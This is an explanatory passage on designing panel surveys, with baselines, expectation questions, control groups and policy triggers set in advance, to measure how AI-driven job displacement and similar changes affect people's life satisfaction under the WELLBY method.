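The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* points out that valuing a policy by its effect on life satisfaction requires ratings from the affected people before and after the change. National figures, such as the 4.9% of adults with low life satisfaction in late 2025 reported by the ONS, Britain's statistics office, are too broad for this purpose. If AI displaced 1% of adults and each lost 0.8 points of life satisfaction, the national average would fall by only 0.008 points, too little for a survey to detect. A government therefore needs a panel with enough people in the occupations and workplaces likely to change.

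The first ratings should come at least two or three years before the change, where possible. By the year before people lost their jobs, their satisfaction had already fallen by 0.217 points. If Odermatt and Stutzer had used that year as the baseline, they would have found a first-year loss of 0.601 points instead of 0.818, missing about a quarter of the drop.

Before the change, the survey should ask people:

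- how satisfied they are with their lives, and how they felt the day before
- how likely they think the change is
- how satisfied they expect to be one, three and five years later, both if it happens and if it does not
- how long they expect to be out of work, if the change is a job loss
- whether they would agree to the change if they had the choice

After the change, the study should repeat the questions about satisfaction and feelings at fixed intervals rather than rely on people's memories of the whole period. It should follow people who quit, drop out or stop using a product, and record their work, pay and time spent with others. Interviewers should also ask what people can no longer do and whether they had any say in the change, because people who have adapted to having few options may still say they are satisfied. Similar people not yet affected by the change should answer the same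 questions.

The government should also announce in advance which results would change its policy. For example, it could commit to extending income support if more than 20% of displaced workers were still out of work after a year, or to withdrawing permission for a monitoring program if stress rose by a stated amount. Otherwise, officials could wait for the results and then decide whether forecasts or experience should count for more.
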